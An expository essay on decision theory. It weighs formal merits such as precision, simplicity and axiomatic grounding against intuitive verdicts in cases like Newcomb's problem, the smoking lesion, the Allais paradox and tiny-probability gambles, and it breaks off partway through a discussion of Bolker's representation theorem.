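# Formal precision and simplicity against verdicts about cases in decision theory

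## Three decision theories and four formal merits

Decision theory is the study of what a person ought to choose, given what she believes and wants. What she should want is a question for other parts of philosophy. Decision theorists ask which available act best serves her wants when she cannot be sure how each act would turn out. Philosophers have proposed several general rules for answering this question, and they test the rules in two ways. One test uses case verdicts, which are judgements about what one ought to choose in a particular described situation. The other is whether the rule itself is exact, usable, derivable from axioms that are hard to deny, and simple. Problems arise when a rule does well on one test and badly on the other.

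### Expected utility and the word "if"

Most of the rules in dispute are versions of one idea. Each possible outcome has a utility, a number that measures how much the agent wants it. An act's expected utility is the sum of these utilities, each multiplied by the probability of getting that outcome if one performs the act. The rule is to pick an act with the highest expected utility.

In Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a student is deciding whether to study for an exam. Passing is worth 1 to her if she has studied and 5 if she has not; failing is worth −8 if she has studied and −2 if she has not. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she doesn't. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study. The probabilities have to vary with the act,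 because if she treated the result as fixed, she would choose not to study, which is better whether she passes or fails.

The dispute is over how the probabilities of outcomes should vary with the act. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute present three rival theories as three readings of the "if" in "the probability of the outcome if one performs the act". They also propose the newest of the three in that paper.

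Evidential decision theory (EDT) takes the "if" to mean ordinary conditional probability. One should choose the act on whose supposed performance one would expect the best outcome:

EU(A) = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ | A) · U(A & Sᵢ)

Here A is an act, and S₁, S₂, … are the possible states of the world, exactly one of which obtains. P is the agent's degree of belief, and P(Sᵢ | A), the probability of Sᵢ given A, is P(Sᵢ & A) divided by P(A). U(A & Sᵢ) is the utility of doing A in state Sᵢ, and Σᵢ means the sum over all the states. Roughly, the best act is the one the agent would be most pleased to learn she will perform.

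Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by the expected utility of their causal effects. Lewis (1988), in *Causal decision theory*, a paper that first appeared in 1981, put the causation into the states:

EU(A) = Σᵢ P(Kᵢ) · U(A & Kᵢ)

Each Kᵢ is a dependency hypothesis, a full specification of how outcomes depend causally on the agent's available acts. The other symbols are as before. The important difference is that P(Kᵢ) is not conditional on A, so the agent does not use her own act as evidence about which hypothesis is true. Earlier causal theorists used the probabilities of conditionals such as "if I were to do A, this outcome would result". Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* shows that the two versions give the same numbers under a few assumptions, chiefly that there is always a definite fact about which outcome each act would produce.

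Functional decision theory (FDT) changes the thing that the agent supposes. She is to choose as if settling the output of the decision function she is computing, wherever that function is computed or modelled. In slightly simplified notation:

EU(a) = E(V | do(F = a))

F is the output of her decision function on her present inputs, a is a possible output, V is the utility of the outcome, and E is the expected value. The symbol "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal reasoning. It means setting a variable directly, recomputing everything downstream of it in a graph of what depends on what, and leaving the rest unchanged. CDT has a formula of the same form, with the agent's physical act in place of F. But FDT's graph must also show what depends on the function's output without any causal link. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence and grant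 that nobody yet has a satisfactory account of how to establish it.

### Newcomb's problem

The three theories agree about the student and about nearly everything else in ordinary life, but they disagree when an act is correlated with something it does not cause. The standard example is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already forecast her choice, putting the million in the opaque box if the forecast was one-boxing and leaving the box empty otherwise. Nothing she does now will change the contents.

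| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let dollars stand for utilities. An evidential theorist reasons that if she one-boxes the opaque box is 99% likely to be full, and if she two-boxes it is 99% likely to be empty. One-boxing is therefore worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. She takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares in one place print $999,000 for the first figure, which is a slip.)

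A causal theorist evaluates both acts using the same probability p that the box is already full. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which comes to p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so she takes both boxes. Two-boxing dominates one-boxing, meaning that it does better in every state.

FDT recommends one-boxing and gives the same expected values as EDT, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, but for a different reason. The predictor forecasts well by modelling how the agent decides. When she supposes that her decision function outputs "one box", she also supposes that the predictor's model of it does the same, and therefore that the opaque box is probably full. She supposes this without believing that her act sends a signal into the past.

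EDT and CDT disagree even when the predictor is much less accurate than this. Let r be its accuracy, the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. By EDT's formula, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000r, and two-boxing is worth 1,001,000(1 − r) + 1,000r, or 1,001,000 − 1,000,000r. One-boxing is worth more when 2,000,000r exceeds 1,001,000, so r only has to be above 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin flip. The essay *An Opinionated Introduction to Newcombology* concludes that milder versions of the problem are common, since people who think somewhat alike can predict one another slightly better than chance.

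Each side has an argument that its supporters find nearly decisive. Two-boxers argue that a friend who could see into the opaque box would want the agent to take both boxes whatever was inside, so the agent should take both without waiting for the advice. One-boxers point out that nearly everyone who one-boxes leaves with a million, nearly everyone who two-boxes leaves with a thousand, and money was the only goal. Two-boxers reply that the one-boxers were lucky in what they were offered. Schwarz compares one-boxers to business-class passengers, who are richer than the people in economy, but not because of where they sit.

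Benford (2010), who worked with Newcomb, reports that Newcomb would have taken one box: "why fight a God-like being?" He also quotes Nozick's observation that almost everyone finds the answer obvious but people divide almost evenly over what it is, with "large numbers thinking that the opposing half is just being silly". So there is no verdict about the subject's most famous case that everyone must accommodate.

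### The smoking lesion

The other standard case has a less contested answer. In an imaginary world, a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, but smoking does not cause cancer. People with the lesion love smoking, and 99% of them develop a fatal cancer, compared with 1% of people without it. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. She must decide whether to smoke, and she cannot tell whether she has the lesion.

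If she treats smoking as a reliable sign of the lesion, EDT's calculation is the same as in Newcomb's problem, with refraining worth $990,000 and smoking $11,000. EDT therefore recommends refraining. To most people this looks like a mistake, since refraining deprives her of a pleasure without protecting her from anything. CDT recommends smoking, because her chance of cancer is the same either way and smoking adds $1,000. FDT also recommends smoking, because the lesion, unlike the predictor, contains no model of her reasoning, and the cancer would not differ if her decision function gave a different output. FDT is thus the only one of the three, as stated, that recommends both one-boxing and smoking, which Yudkowsky and Soares count heavily in its favour.

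Defenders of EDT reply that a real smoker would notice her craving, which would already tell her what there was to learn about the lesion, so lighting the cigarette would be no further bad news. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves call the problem "badly confused". If everyone in the agent's population followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and the correlation she is worrying about would not exist. They advise philosophers to drop the example and use better ones against EDT, but the example is still the quickest way to see what causal theorists object to.

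### Four merits that come apart

Lewis rejected evidential decision theory (EDT), which leaves out causation, but he called it "simple, elegant, powerful, and conceptually economical" before adding, "Unfortunately it is not quite right." Schwarz, introducing the same theory, lists three advantages: probabilistic independence is better understood than causal independence, the theory's ranking of acts follows from a general account of how desirable any proposition is, and it often makes expected utilities easier to compute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* adds that Richard Jeffrey, whose 1965 book gave EDT its classic form, left causation out for the sake of parsimony. These remarks describe four distinct merits, and a rule can have any of them without the others.

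Precision is the degree to which a full description of a choice determines what a theory recommends. Tractability is how easily one can calculate those recommendations or prove the theory's consequences. A theory has axiomatic grounding when someone has derived it from axioms, usually conditions on preference such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer A to C". Simplicity is how few principles and concepts the theory needs.

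It is easy to state a simple rule that is imprecise. One example is "multiply the utility of each outcome by the probability of its state, add up, and choose the highest total". In Newcomb's problem, this rule favors two-boxing by $1,000 if the states are "the box is full" and "the box is empty". If the states are instead "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, it favors one-boxing by $990,000 to $11,000. The boxes and the agent's beliefs are the same in both cases, so the rule gives no verdict until someone specifies which states are admissible. The two older theories each make the rule longer by adding a different requirement. EDT requires states that are probabilistically independent of the acts, while CDT requires states that are causally independent of them.

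A rule can also be precise without being tractable. The rule "bet that a computer program will eventually stop if and only if it will" gives exactly one right bet for every program, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can work out that bet for every program. Decision theories face a milder version of this problem. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that an agent with a realistic stock of beliefs could not solve the equations for any of the three theories, because she could not search through all her possible acts, so they study very small models instead.

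A theory can also become more tractable without changing. Schwarz describes a choice between £10 for sure and a coin flip for £20 or nothing, where nobody tosses the coin unless the agent takes the gamble. Suitable states are hard to list, since "the coin lands heads" has no clear application if she declines. EDT needs no new principle to avoid this difficulty. One can skip the states and weight the outcomes directly by their probabilities given each act, which gives £10 for the sure option and 0.5 × £20 + 0.5 × £0 = £10 for the gamble. If her utility is proportional to money, she may choose either.

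CDT was in circulation for some years before Armendt gave it an axiomatic foundation, which he said put the theory "on an equal footing" with competitors that already had one. His proof did not make the rule shorter or its recommendations more definite. FDT has an axiomatic foundation but still no account of the relation at its centre. Yudkowsky and Soares borrow the foundation from an existing representation theorem, a proof that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility.

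A rule can have several of these merits and still be worthless. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine "alphabetical decision theory", the rule of choosing whichever act comes first alphabetically. An act's place in the alphabet has no bearing on whether it is a good choice, but once each act has an agreed name, the rule is exact, easy to apply and short enough to state in one line.

Alphabetical choice is easy to reject because its verdicts are uniformly hopeless. The three serious theories are harder to judge. EDT has a strong claim to all four merits but is usually thought to get the lesion case wrong. FDT gives the answers that many people want in both cases, but it relies on a relation that its proponents cannot yet specify. Everyday examples may not help, since Horwich (2022) argues in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem* that intuitions about familiar decisions cannot settle the dispute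 between CDT and EDT. That leaves strange cases, about which people disagree, and the formal merits, which alphabetical choice can have too. When a formal merit conflicts with a verdict about a case, which should we give up?

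## When axioms conflict with strong preferences

Decision theorists have often answered that question by giving up the verdict, at least when the theory's formal merit was that it could be derived from axioms. An axiom seems undeniable when stated in general terms, but then someone describes a choice in which most people's preferences violate it. The theorist has to say either that most people are irrational or that the axiom is false. This has happened with a pair of lottery choices that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s, and again with tiny chances of enormous goods. EDT, CDT and FDT agree about both cases, because neither involves a predictor or a lesion and the agent's choice is no evidence about which ticket will win. The dispute is over the expected-utility formula that all three theories share.

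### The Allais choices

An agent chooses between A and B, and then, separately, between C and D:

- A: $1,000,000 for certain
- B: a 10% chance of $5,000,000, an 89% chance of $1,000,000 and a 1% chance of nothing
- C: an 11% chance of $1,000,000, otherwise nothing
- D: a 10% chance of $5,000,000, otherwise nothing

In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, the philosopher Lara Buchak describes why a typical person prefers A to B and D to C. A guarantees a million, and to them B's larger prize does not make up for the risk of getting nothing. With C and D they will probably get nothing either way, so they gladly give up one percentage point of probability for a prize five times as large.

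No assignment of utilities makes both preferences consistent with maximising expected utility. Let u(5), u(1) and u(0) be the utilities of five million, one million and nothing.

1. She prefers A to B, so u(1) > 0.10·u(5) + 0.89·u(1) + 0.01·u(0).
2. Subtracting 0.89·u(1) from both sides gives 0.11·u(1) > 0.10·u(5) + 0.01·u(0).
3. She prefers D to C, so 0.10·u(5) + 0.90·u(0) > 0.11·u(1) + 0.89·u(0).
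4. Subtracting 0.89·u(0) from both sides gives 0.10·u(5) + 0.01·u(0) > 0.11·u(1).

Lines 2 and 4 contradict each other. The derivation holds however she values money, so she can't resolve the contradiction by saying that the first million matters more than the next four.

She has broken the independence axiom. In *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, Gustafsson (2020) states the axiom as requiring that anyone who prefers X to Y also prefer a lottery between X and Z to a lottery between Y and Z with the same probability of Z. Let X be a certain million and Y a 10-in-11 chance of five million. A gives an 11% chance of X, B gives an 11% chance of Y, and both give a million in the remaining 89% of cases. C and D are the same as A and B, except that they give nothing in the remaining 89%. Independence therefore permits preferring A and C,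 or B and D, but not A and D.

Allais put choices like these, with different sums, to the statistician Leonard Savage at a conference in Paris in 1952. Savage was developing his own axiomatic derivation of expected utility. One of his axioms, the sure-thing principle, is a close relative of independence: where two acts have the same result in some states, those states should make no difference to which act one prefers. Savage nevertheless chose as most people do. Later he relabelled the prizes by lottery ticket, supposing that someone draws one of 100 at random. Ahmed, in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, a review of Buchak's book, divides the tickets in the same way:

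| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| B | $0 | $5,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| C | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| D | $0 | $5,000,000 | $0 |

Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so Savage concluded that they should not matter. On the other eleven tickets, both choices are between a certain million and a ten-in-eleven chance of five million. Savage decided he would take the certain million, so he switched from D to C and wrote that he had "corrected an error."

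Savage could have satisfied the sure-thing principle equally well by keeping D and switching from A to B. He decided which preference to change by consulting his preference about the eleven tickets, which is itself a verdict about a case.

Whether ordinary preferences count against an axiom depends on what kind of claim the axiom is. According to Heukelom's *A history of the Allais paradox* (2014), Allais took every axiom to be an empirical claim that observations could refute directly, while Savage took axioms to be generalised characterisations, so the two sides never found common ground. Ahmed remarks that a mismatch between Savage's theory and actual practice may be "neither here nor there" if the theory is about how people ought to choose. But Savage also reported changing his mind on reflection, and experimenters can test whether other people do the same.

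### What people do when they see the conflict

MacCrimmon (1968) gave business executives problems that test the axioms and discussed their answers with them. Most who had violated an axiom came to agree that they had made a mistake, though people may agree with an expert out of politeness. Slovic and Tversky, in "Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?" (1974), used written arguments instead. Each of 29 people made the Allais choices, read an argument for the opposite position and chose again. The Allais pattern was still the most common.

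Those choices were hypothetical, and 29 is a small sample. Experimenters have since repeated the test with 147 people, whom they paid according to their choices. At first 41% violated the sure-thing principle, split about evenly between Allais's direction and the reverse. The violators then read Savage's argument, and everyone else read Allais's. Afterward, 32 of the 60 violators complied, and 31 of the 87 who had complied moved to the Allais pattern. About 41% again violated the principle, but 50 people now did so in Allais's direction and only 11 in the other.

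Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, reached a conclusion closer to Savage's by a different method. Their 110 laboratory subjects, mostly Ohio State undergraduates, first saw six axioms as abstract rules about coloured circles, each standing for an unspecified lottery. For each rule, they decided whether to let it choose for them or to choose for themselves, and their pay could depend on the answer. They then chose among actual lotteries designed to provoke violations. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule they had adopted and their lottery choices, and could drop the rule, change the choices, do both or do nothing.

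In the abstract, 83% of subjects wanted independence to determine their choices, but 75% of those subjects then violated it. The experimenters had also included an opposite for each axiom, designed to be unappealing, to test whether subjects simply liked following rules. They later ran a shorter version online with 500 people. The table shows the share of conflicts that ended in each way, omitting a small remainder in which people did something else.

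| Rule in conflict with the person's choices | Left the conflict alone | Dropped the rule | Changed lotteries to fit the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms, laboratory | 37% | 13% | 47% |
| Independence, laboratory | 47% | 16% | 34% |
| Opposite of independence, laboratory | 38% | 28% | 24% |
| Independence, online | 40% | 24% | 31% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 41% | 22% | 31% |

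Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations of the axioms can be mistakes by people's own lights, and the first row supports this. The evidence about independence is weaker. Far fewer people chose the opposite axiom (14% in the laboratory and 25% online) than chose independence, so subjects were not agreeing to every rule they saw. But the online subjects who did choose the opposite axiom were just as willing to change their lottery choices to fit it as other people were to fit independence. Some of the movement towards independence may therefore come from a wish to obey whatever rule one has just endorsed. Online subjects with above-average scores on a test of cognitive reflection dropped independence about as often as they changed their lotteries (30% against 27%), which is also awkward for Savage. Lower scorers were the ones who mostly deferred to the axiom.

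*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) distinguishes two experimental approaches. One asks people whether they endorse an axiom stated in abstract terms before they see the lotteries. The other presents the lotteries directly. The order could matter a good deal, because someone who endorses a rule about coloured circles has not yet seen which of her preferences it would require her to give up.

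### Buchak's reply

Buchak thinks the common preferences are rational and the axiom is too strong. Two people can agree about how much each prize is worth and how likely each act is to produce it, and still differ over how to pursue what they want. One may care more about guaranteeing a decent minimum, while the other cares more about keeping a very good result possible. Expected utility theory can explain the cautious person's choices only by assuming that extra money matters less and less to them. But Buchak's character Bob gets as much from a second $50 as from the first, and he still prefers a certain $50 to a coin flip for $100 or nothing.

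She also cites a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin. Suppose an agent would refuse a coin flip between losing $100 and gaining $110, however rich she is. If she refuses because each extra dollar is worth less to her than the last, she must also refuse a coin flip between losing $1,000 and gaining any sum at all. Hardly anyone has that preference, so the trouble for expected utility extends beyond one odd pair of lotteries.

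Buchak's alternative is risk-weighted expected utility. One starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. For outcomes x₁ to xₙ, ordered from worst to best:

REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂)·[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(pₙ)·[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

Here pᵢ is the probability of getting xᵢ or better. The risk function r never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. Buchak uses r(p) = p² as one example for a cautious agent. With this function, a coin flip for $100 or nothing is worth only $25 to someone who values money as Bob does.

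The agent with r(p) = p² makes the Allais choices if her utilities for nothing, one million and five million are 0, 1 and 2. A is worth 1, and B is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901, so she prefers A to B. C is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121, and D is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02, so she prefers D to C. Raising the chance of a prize from 99% to 100% adds 0.0199 to its weight, nearly ten times as much as raising it from 10% to 11%. With the same utilities, an ordinary expected utility maximiser would choose B and D.

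Some theorists keep both the verdict and the axiom by redescribing the prizes. Ending up with nothing may be worse after turning down a certain million, because of the regret. B's worst outcome then has a lower utility than D's, and the contradiction disappears. Some people may choose for this reason, but Buchak's typical chooser is comparing how the possible results are spread and need not expect any regret.

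### Paying to avoid a choice

The standard answer to Buchak is that people with the Allais preferences will sometimes give up money for nothing. This answer adapts an argument for transitivity, the axiom that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. The textbook chapter *Decision Theory* mentions a student who preferred eating out to cooking, a friend's cooking to eating out, and his own cooking to the friend's. Someone could repeatedly lead him through all three options and back to the dinner he started with, charging him a little for each switch. Philosophers call such a sequence of trades a money pump.

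A pump for the Allais preferences also requires that the agent can foresee what she will want later. Suppose the agent from the worked example is about to receive A. She will first hear whether the winning ticket is among the first eleven. If it is, she may swap her certain million for ten chances in eleven of five million. The gamble will then be worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, against 1 for the million, so she will swap. But planning to swap amounts to choosing B, and she now prefers A to B. If someone offers to remove the option for $100, she will therefore pay. She could have kept both the million and the $100 by not swapping.

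An agent who would refuse the swap has the same problem with the other pair. She prefers D now, foresees that she will choose C later, and pays to prevent that choice.

*Money-Pump Arguments* defends independence and transitivity in this way, along with completeness, the axiom that one can rank any two options. Its case is weaker for continuity, which says roughly that no outcome is infinitely better than another. Gustafsson argues from fairly weak assumptions for a restricted version of independence that still rules out the Allais preferences. Buchak concedes part of the charge. As Russell and Isaacs (2020) point out in *Infinite Prospects*, she grants that on her theory "more information is not always better for decision-making".

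A defender of the Allais preferences can reply that the agent should decide at the start not to swap and then keep to that plan, as a sensible person would. Russell and Isaacs call this policy "giving up", because she would be ignoring her preferences at every decision after the first. Other philosophers hold that norms of rationality apply only to a person at a single moment. On their view, her earlier and later selves are like two players in a prisoner's dilemma, each of whom acts rationally though both would do better if both acted otherwise. The money pump persuades only someone who thinks it irrational to pay for what one could have had free, and although most people do think so, that judgment is itself a verdict about a case.

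### Tiny chances of enormous goods

Transitivity is harder to doubt than independence, and it leads to a more extreme conflict. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, present it as a series of trades:

1. God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life.
2. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999.
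3. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², or about 0.998.
4. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.
5. After 50,000 trades the ticket gives 10^50,000 years, with a probability below one in 10²¹. Its owner dies that night, as anyone could have predicted.

Every trade looks well worth making, but making all of them looks insane. There are three ways out:

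- A reckless theory recommends giving up any certain good, however great, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of some much greater one.
- A timid theory sometimes permits refusing an increase in the payoff, no matter how large, in order to avoid a slight fall in its probability.
- A non-transitive theory allows each ticket to be better than the one before it without the last being better than the first.

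The proof that these are the only options starts with any certain good. If timidity is false, a large enough payoff always makes up for a slight fall in probability, so a series of improvements can lead from certainty down to any positive probability, however small. By transitivity, the last prospect is better than the first, as recklessness implies.

Whether someone who maximises expected utility is reckless or timid depends on whether their utility has an upper limit. If it has none, then for any good x and any probability p above zero, there is a payoff more than 1/p times as good as x, and a chance p of that payoff is better than getting x for certain. Buchak's theory has the same consequence when r(p) is above zero, because it values a chance p of y at r(p)·u(y), which also grows without limit if utility does.

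A person who is sure that the last ticket is worse than the first will want a timid theory, but Beckstead and Thomas show that timid theories have strange verdicts of their own. Suppose such a theory ranks a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives no lower than a 9.9% chance of saving any number. We can alter the 10% prospect so that, in 99 of every 100 cases where it would have saved 1,000 people, it saves 10,000, and in the remaining case it saves 999. The altered prospect is surely better. We can repeat the change, each time multiplying the larger number by ten and subtracting one from the smaller. After a thousand such improvements, the prospect is a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise nobody. By transitivity, it is better than the original, which contradicts the theory's ranking.

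An upper limit on value also makes the value of helping people on Earth depend on what has happened elsewhere. If enough wonderful lives have already existed in remote galaxies, total value is close to the limit, and relieving extreme poverty on Earth would add almost nothing to it.

Ignoring very small probabilities is not a simple solution either. Any outcome has a tiny probability if it is described finely enough, so we would end up ignoring everything. Beckstead and Thomas repair the idea by ignoring only the extreme ends of the range of outcomes, except to break ties. But then creating 10⁸⁰ good lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one good life with a probability just above it.

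The verdict against the last ticket may also be less trustworthy than it feels. Russell and Isaacs cite an experiment in which people would pay no more to save 20,000 birds than to save 2,000. If we are that insensitive to a tenfold difference, our reaction to 10^50,000 years may not be reliable.

### An axiom on the other side

So far the axioms seem to favour recklessness, and the only objection to it is a gut reaction. Russell and Isaacs argue that unbounded utility violates an axiom too. In their example, Lin values every extra dollar equally and owns a ticket for the St Petersburg gamble, in which someone flips a coin until it lands heads. The ticket pays $2 if the coin lands heads on the first flip, $4 if it first does so on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. A version that pays nothing if the first heads comes after the nth flip has an expected value of n dollars. The full gamble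 never pays less than this version and might pay more, so it is worth more to Lin than n dollars, however large n is, even though it is certain to pay only a finite sum.

A stranger offers Lin $100 and another such ticket, which depends on a different coin, in exchange for hers. The trip to make the trade will cost only $50, so she goes. At the stranger's door she learns that his coin first landed heads on the fourth flip, which makes his ticket worth $16. Her own ticket is worth more to her than $116, so she refuses the trade and goes home, having lost $50. She would have refused whatever finite sum the stranger's ticket paid, so she could have known before she set out that she would regret the trip.

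Lin has violated what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. The principle applies when the possibilities are divided into cases, perhaps infinitely many, each with positive probability. If one option is at least as good as another in every case, and better in at least one, it must be better overall. Lin prefers the stranger's ticket given any particular result for her own, and prefers her own given any particular result for the stranger's. To follow the principle, she would therefore have to prefer each ticket to the other, which is impossible.

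In Russell and Isaacs's formulation, Savage's sure-thing principle is the same principle restricted to finitely many cases. They think the best arguments for it, about foreseeable losses and paying to avoid information, carry over to infinitely many. Buchak can ignore this, since she rejects the finite principle. Someone who used the finite principle to overrule the Allais preferences cannot so easily ignore the infinite version when it rules out unbounded utility. They could reply that infinite cases are different. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne have argued that they are, partly because in some infinite problems every available strategy is worse than some other, so nobody can be blamed for choosing a bad one. But that excuse does not apply to Lin, because she could have stayed at home.

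The principle rules out an endless sequence of prospects, each at least twice as good as the one before. It still allows for infinite value, so someone can satisfy it while thinking a trip to the aquarium is infinitely better than a trip to the park.

Beckstead and Thomas reach a similar result without assuming expected utility. A reckless agent can find a payoff such that a 1/2 chance of it beats some given good, then a larger payoff such that a 1/4 chance of it beats getting the first payoff for certain, and so on. A gamble that combines all these chances is better than each of its possible outcomes. If whatever beats every possible outcome of a gamble also beats the gamble, then this gamble is better than itself. To avoid this conclusion, a reckless theorist must deny either that principle or the even more obvious one that an option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least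 as well whatever happens.

### Where an axiom gets its authority

Theorists can prove much from these axioms, but the proofs do not show that the axioms are true. Savage accepted the sure-thing principle because tickets 12 to 100 seemed irrelevant to him. People accept transitivity because a cycle of preferences seems absurd, or because it seems foolish to pay to return to where one started. A philosopher who holds that verdicts about cases are never reasons would have to explain why the same doubt does not apply to these judgements.

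One possible reason to trust an axiom over a verdict about a case is its generality. An axiom covers countless choices, most of which raise no difficulty, whereas the verdict against it may come from a single bizarre example. This advantage is limited, because the easy choices usually fit a weaker axiom too. Buchak's theory, for example, rejects part of independence but respects transitivity and never ranks a prospect lower because a good outcome has become more likely. An everyday choice that fits both independence and these weaker requirements is no evidence for the part Buchak rejects, which makes a difference only in cases like Allais's, where people disagree.

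A better defence is to show where the opposing verdict came from. The ticket table does this for someone who finds, on looking at it, that she had been giving weight to tickets that don't matter to her. Another person may look at the same table and still think that certainty is worth something, because the 89 shared tickets determine whether she has a guarantee to lose. She understands the principle but doesn't find it obvious, and calling it an axiom gives her no further reason to change her mind.

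In the devil's tickets case, each trade looks good, the last ticket looks worse than the first, and betterness looks transitive, but these claims can't all be true. Most theorists keep transitivity because giving it up would force them to revise so much else. Beckstead and Thomas are also not inclined to reject it, though they acknowledge that someone could read their arguments against giving up either of the other claims as a case against transitivity.

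## What representation theorems can and cannot decide

A proof can show that anyone who accepts its axioms is committed to much more, even if it cannot show that the axioms are true. Representation theorems do this for expected utility. They start from axioms about preference that don't mention numbers. They then show that if a person's preferences satisfy the axioms, there are a probability function and a utility function such that she prefers one option to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. If rationality requires satisfying the axioms, it seems to follow that rationality requires maximising expected utility. EDT, CDT and FDT use different probabilities to calculate expected utility, so one might hope that a theorem would also show which probabilities are right.

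### Savage's theorem

Savage published the best-known representation theorem in 1954. He began with states of the world, which the agent cannot affect, and outcomes, which she cares about. An act is any assignment of outcomes to states. In an example from the textbook chapter *Decision Theory*, someone who is 30% confident of rain is deciding whether to take an umbrella. Carrying it on a dry day has a utility of −1, getting wet has −10, and the other two outcomes have 0. Taking it has an expected utility of 0.7 × (−1) = −0.7 and leaving it has 0.3 × (−10) = −3, so she takes it.

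Savage's proof derives her probabilities and utilities from her preferences. We learn little from one preference, since with these utilities anyone more than one-eleventh confident of rain would take the umbrella. But we can also ask which bets she prefers. Suppose an urn holds 100 numbered balls that she thinks equally likely to be drawn, and every bet has the same prize. If she would rather bet on rain than on balls 1 to 29, but would rather bet on balls 1 to 31 than on rain, her probability for rain is between 29% and 31%. With more balls, we could narrow the range further. To find her utilities, we assign 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. If she is indifferent between some other outcome and a 60% chance of the best, and otherwise the worst, that outcome has a utility of 0.6. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, as on a temperature scale, but only one probability function fits her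 preferences.

The Stanford Encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory* lists six axioms behind this result. In rough terms:

1. She can rank any two acts, and her ranking is transitive.
2. She obeys the sure-thing principle.
3. If she prefers one outcome to another, she prefers it in every state that she thinks possible.
4. The size of a prize makes no difference to which event she would rather stake it on.
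5. She is not indifferent between all acts.
6. If she prefers one act to another, she can divide the states into finitely many events, each so unlikely that changing either act's result in one of them, to any outcome at all, would not reverse her preference.

Transitivity and the sure-thing principle are the obvious candidates for demands of reason, although people with the Allais preferences violate the sure-thing principle. It is more doubtful that reason demands being able to rank everything, since a sensible person may never have compared two very different careers. The third and fourth axioms are there partly so that we can infer beliefs from preferences. Someone who likes having an umbrella more in the rain than in the sun violates the third, unless we describe her outcomes more fully. The entry calls the last two axioms structural, meaning that the proof requires them even if rationality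 doesn't. A person who is indifferent to everything violates the fifth and may still be consistent, but we can't infer her beliefs from her choices. The sixth requires infinitely many states, but a person can rationally distinguish only a few kinds of weather.

Savage also required the agent to rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states. One of these assignments gives her a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains, which no one could bring about. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* objects that this requirement forces her to have preferences about things she knows to be impossible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu later obtained essentially the same result with a weaker requirement, using only two acts that have the same outcome in every state.

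Savage's representation theorem does not help decide Newcomb's problem. His simple formula favours two-boxing or one-boxing depending on which states someone uses to describe the problem, and an agent could satisfy all six axioms with either choice.

### One set of propositions

Jeffrey's theory removes the need to choose. In it, acts, states and outcomes are all propositions, and the agent ranks them by how much she would welcome learning that they are true. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the corresponding theorem. Under its central axiom, averaging, if two propositions cannot both be true and the agent prefers the first to the second, she must rank "one or the other is true" between them. The value of a proposition is then the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities given that it is true. When the proposition describes an act, this is EDT's formula.

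The agent no longer has to rank wet strolls in dry weather, because she can leave out whatever she is certain won't happen. But Bolker's proof has its own structural requirement, which is that she can endlessly divide every proposition she considers possible into finer ones. His theorem also determines her probabilities and utilities less precisely than Savage's does.

Suppose a football supporter cares only about whether her team wins or loses. She thinks the two equally likely and gives them utilities of 1 and −1. We can multiply each possibility's probability by 1 + u/2, where u is its utility, and divide its utility by the same factor. A win then has a probability of 75% and a utility of 2/3, while a loss has a probability of 25% and a utility of −2. Every proposition keeps its place in her ranking, so we can't determine from her preferences whether she thinks a win and a loss are equally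 likely.

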